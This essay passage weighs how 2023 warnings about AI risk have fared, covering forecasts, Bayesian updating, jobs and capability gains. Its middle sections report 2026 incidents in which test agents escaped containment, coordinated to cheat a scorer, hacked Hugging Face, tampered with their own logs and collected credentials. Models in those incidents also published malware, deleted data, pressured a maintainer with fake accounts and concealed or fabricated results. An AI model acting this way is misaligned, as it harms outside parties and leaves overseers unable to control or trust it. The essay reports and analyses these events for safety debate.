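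In December 2025, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August, and most of the interviewees who spoke about their timelines now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. None of this had changed their minds about the risk. Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, said that even thirty years would be soon enough to justify a great deal of work. They may well be right, but if the danger could be thirty years away, nobody can check their warnings for a long time.

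*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check. It describes a takeoff in 2027. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about how confident its authors were. They called 2027 their modal year, meaning the most likely one, but most of them expected the takeoff to come later. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2029, the median. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when they began writing, the story's timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By the time they published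 it, Kokotajlo's median had moved later.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used the date against the authors in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), pointing out on 23 November that 2027 was about six weeks away and adding that "mercifully" the medians were somewhat longer. He reported the forecast accurately, but his joke works best on readers who think the scenario puts extinction in 2027 rather than 2030. Pinker also noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without a date. That estimate is much harder to test than anything in *AI 2027*.

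If 2027 passes without a takeoff, the AI 2027 scenario will have been wrong about its most likely year, and its authors should lose some credibility, though less than people who had been sure of that year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the group had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. It also criticizes newspapers for comparing the group's old modal year with its new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

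Since then they have revised their forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the group's timelines slightly again. People who were only postponing a failed prophecy would probably move the date only later. The group also defines the milestone in a way outsiders can check, as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

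Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also gave a date in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article from August 2025. "We're two years away from something we could lose control over", he said. He therefore expects the later systems to arrive by August 2027, after which his institute will no longer be able to reply that the warnings were about systems that don't exist yet.

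### How much a quiet period should count

A formula can extend the earlier comparison of cautious and confident forecasters to any probability. The numbers here are illustrative. Take a person who begins undecided, with even odds between two views. The risk view gave a probability *q* that AI would cause a catastrophe by the end of 2026, and the sceptical view gave a probability of about zero. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptical view had expected that outcome with certainty and the risk view with probability 1 − *q*. The risk view's new probability is its share of the total:

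(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

If *q* was 2%, confidence in the risk view falls only from 50% to 49.5%. If *q* was 50%, it falls to 33%, and if *q* was 90%, to 9%. Hinton's main estimate for when smarter-than-human AI would arrive started at 2028, which suggests a small *q*. Someone who read the headlines about Clifford and thought mass deaths were nearly certain by 2025 should have changed their mind a great deal.

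When a warning covers a long period and the event doesn't happen, confidence in the warning should fall slowly at first and then quickly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined being 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After one day without the event, that confidence barely changes. After 990 days, it is down to about 50%, because nearly all of the period has passed. The same reasoning will apply to risk-concerned people who gave a range of years as the end of that range approaches.

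The formula includes only the absence of catastrophe. If AI systems have meanwhile become better at the things that would make them dangerous, or have begun to resist control, that is evidence for the risk view and could outweigh the lack of a catastrophe so far.

### Whether precautions prevented the harm

Some defenders of the 2023 warnings argue that harm was coming and that precautions prevented it, and they often compare AI with the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for over a decade, governments spent billions, and a United Nations centre tracked how well each country had prepared. These repairs were a large part of why 1 January 2000 brought no great disruption, but many people decided afterwards that the fuss had been unnecessary.

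Engineers could support that claim by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired program, watching it fail, repairing it and running the test again. This showed that the fault was real and the repair worked, but not that planes would have crashed or power grids collapsed without the repairs, since a failure could be as minor as a wrong date on an invoice.

The pause never happened, so it cannot have prevented any harm, but other precautions might have. According to Amodei, Anthropic found that its models could help with some steps toward a biological weapon, then trained them to refuse dangerous requests and built systems to detect users who made them. To show that such measures prevented an attack, someone would first have to test the same models without their safeguards. If novices planned a weapon no better with these models than with a search engine, the safeguards had little to prevent.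 Records showing that the safeguards had stopped people with real intent and a working laboratory would be stronger evidence.

Another comparison is with models that lack dependable safeguards. Amodei warned that bad actors might steal a model or repurpose an openly available one. If open models become as capable as the protected ones were and still nobody uses them in an attack, the companies' safeguards are probably not the main reason for the absence of attacks. The difficulty of laboratory work, or a shortage of people who want to commit mass murder, would explain it better.

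Y2K is a weaker comparison for loss of control. Programmers knew how to repair a date, and by late 1999 governments were fairly confident that the repairs had worked. Researchers have no agreed method for making a superintelligent AI do what people intend, so success with present models may not carry over to stronger ones. The prevention argument also weakens the case for a pause, because if ordinary safeguards were enough to keep the models after GPT-4 from doing great harm, laboratories did not need to stop training those models to keep people safe.

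## What has happened since 2023

The accelerationist argument assumes that the predicted harms did not happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute raised the risks of propaganda, job automation, machines that outsmart people and loss of control. Employment figures so far support the assumption for jobs. It is much harder to defend for loss of control after the events of 2026, although the damage was small.

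### Propaganda and jobs

The question about propaganda is difficult to score because the institute did not say whether it meant the amount of false material people could have seen or the effect on their beliefs and votes. A count of fake articles or videos measures only the amount. Neither the existence of AI fakes nor the fact that elections went ahead therefore shows whether the institute was right.

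Mass unemployment has not arrived. In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project put unemployment at 4.3% and said the last three jobs reports had shown significant growth. A year earlier, Dario Amodei had warned that unemployment could reach 20%, though he gave no firm date.

A low national unemployment rate can hide serious job losses in particular occupations, however. Suppose that the occupations most open to automation employ 5% of all workers and lose a tenth of their jobs. Even if none of the workers who lost their jobs found other work, unemployment would rise by only half a percentage point. A low rate rules out a general collapse of employment, but young people looking for their first programming job, for example, could still be having serious trouble finding one.

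### How far models have passed GPT-4

Amodei (2026) judges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. By 2026, single runs in Anthropic's security tests involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

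Most of the 2023 warnings were about what could happen if AI became more capable, and the models of 2023 and 2024 mostly lacked the abilities those warnings described. Their good record is therefore weak evidence about systems that can break into computers, and the record of 2026 is more informative.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got around the controls, communicated through a shared file store and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

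Those counts come from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, with limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Nearly all the discussion on the message board was about those 198 tasks. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make the answers look honestly earned. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions. Neither the attack nor the tampering raised their scores, because OpenAI's version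 of the scorer did not check how they had found an answer.

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. The episode looks more like Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 worry about systems that set their own subgoals and seek control. It did not require a machine to be alive or to hate anyone, which is what Marc Andreessen thought people feared.

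The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Amodei took the incident very seriously but conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal.

The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, but it did not know about the break-in for a week. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and three days later it traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI had temporarily and partially lost control of them, and it called the incident a "warning shot".

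Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

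Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later changed its mind about Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It called the incidents serious but narrow. Each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done.

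Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. But in a staged repeat of this kind of test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The incidents were rare mainly because models seldom had both an order to attack something and an open connection. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time, which supports the accelerationist view that developers can correct these faults. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took them only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

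The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, in 43 attempts. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but still considered the incident serious.

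AISI's researchers later rebuilt the test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

OpenAI has since published further cases. In September, it published six reports of agents that concealed mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission during training and testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In October, it disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken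 months to discover or disclose them.

### How seriously to take them

Sceptics have a reasonable case. Sharp called the Hugging Face incident interesting but said the fallout was "exceptionally limited" and that safety organisations had arguably described it far too dramatically. Ross McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He thinks the basic precautions of the last thirty years still decide whether an attack succeeds. The testers had also switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of these models and told the models to break into things. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

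The containment argument works best for Anthropic's four incidents, which a properly isolated network would have prevented. It is weaker for OpenAI's, because OpenAI had put up barriers and the agents found ways through them. The 2023 warnings were also partly about containment. If people can use powerful AI safely only while every barrier holds, it is very important that companies notice when one fails, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect that its barriers had failed.

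The incidents include some of the smaller failures one would expect to see first if the warnings about loss of control were sound, such as agents escaping a test environment and falsifying records. They do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. David Shapiro wrote in 2025 that AI had shown no sign of becoming more dangerous as it advanced. That claim no longer holds, because GPT-4 could not have done what these agents did.

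### Developers who want to slow down

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic published a report calling for the option of a pause, whose title CFR gives as "When AI builds itself". Anthropic wrote that effectively slowing development to gain time "would likely be a good thing", and suggested nuclear arms-control agreements as a loose model. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

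On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress.

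This was a smaller request than the one in 2023. The employees wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down, and did not ask anyone to use them yet. Some were firmly against a halt. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories. It also quotes a rough tally by company:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees |
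|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Sam Altman complained in 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, but later said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes to its own pace were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowing that outsiders could verify, not "ad hoc decisions".

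Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

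His sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei's essay still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The institute had asked every laboratory for a pause more than four times as long as Anthropic's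 six-week delay.

Commercial motives could explain some of this, but they are a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that binds everyone would suit whichever company is ahead. But Alexander (2026) documents in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

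The signatories can be sincere and still be wrong. Employees have seen unreleased models, so their statements are useful evidence of what those models can do and how fast they are improving. But any claim about whether later systems will escape human control is a forecast about systems nobody has experience of. The signatories were also self-selected and made up about 4% of the staff of those three companies.

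Beliefs can also spread for reasons unrelated to evidence. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views, while earlier resignations with much the same message had drawn a few million or fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference partly to growing public anger about data centres. He also described how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

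### The sceptics' own forecasts

Failed predictions should count against people who dismissed the warnings about AI as much as against those who gave them. David Sacks's August 2025 post has held up fairly well on competition. He wrote that the leading models were close together, and in November 2026 Amodei said the American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. No developer has used self-improving AI to gain a large lead over the others.

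Sacks's statement that models could not set their own objectives has held up less well. People still gave OpenAI's agents their tasks in July, but some agents abandoned those tasks for aims they had picked up from each other. Sacks's argument against a rapid takeoff has also weakened, because it relied on there being little evidence of AI improving itself. Amodei now says that such self-improvement has begun across the industry. He has a stake in the matter, and the employees were more cautious in their letter, writing only that companies believed they "could be close" to automating AI research.

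Steven Pinker has a worse record on what AI would be able to do. He is sceptical about AI risk but not an accelerationist, so his mistakes don't count against people who want faster development. In October 2026 Alexander listed doubts Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether AI would get much better. The 2022 example came from a debate about simple arithmetic. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do it.

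Alexander, who is Pinker's opponent, chose the examples, and one of them is hard to score. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and whether it has done so depends on what one measures. These failures also do not refute Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system can know only what someone has observed or tested. Alexander replied that he needs only the modest claim that each generation is more capable than the last, and that at some point one will exceed people. A person who underestimated AI's abilities may still be right that people can control it, just as OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2 does not show that later models are safe.

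### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

Amodei considers the pause letter's warning sound but thinks a pause in 2023 was the wrong remedy. He wants to slow down now, but wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. He thought that studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and test ways to prevent it.

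A commentator named Nick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached a similar conclusion. He said that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months "might decide how this goes".

This is a strong objection to a pause for laboratory research, but the institute also wanted time for outside auditors, new regulators and a way to track large pools of computing power. None of those depended on having a model that could misbehave. In July 2026 the employees wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field down. An earlier start would have been useful, but governments could have begun in 2023 without a pause, and six months is very little time to set up a regulator, let alone an international agreement.

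A pause would probably also have delayed later models by less than its full length, since companies could have kept buying chips and improving their methods. If it had delayed them by the full six months, the incidents of July 2026 might have come in January 2027. That would have helped only if companies and governments had used the extra time to prepare. But Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, some people would have died waiting for the delayed cures.
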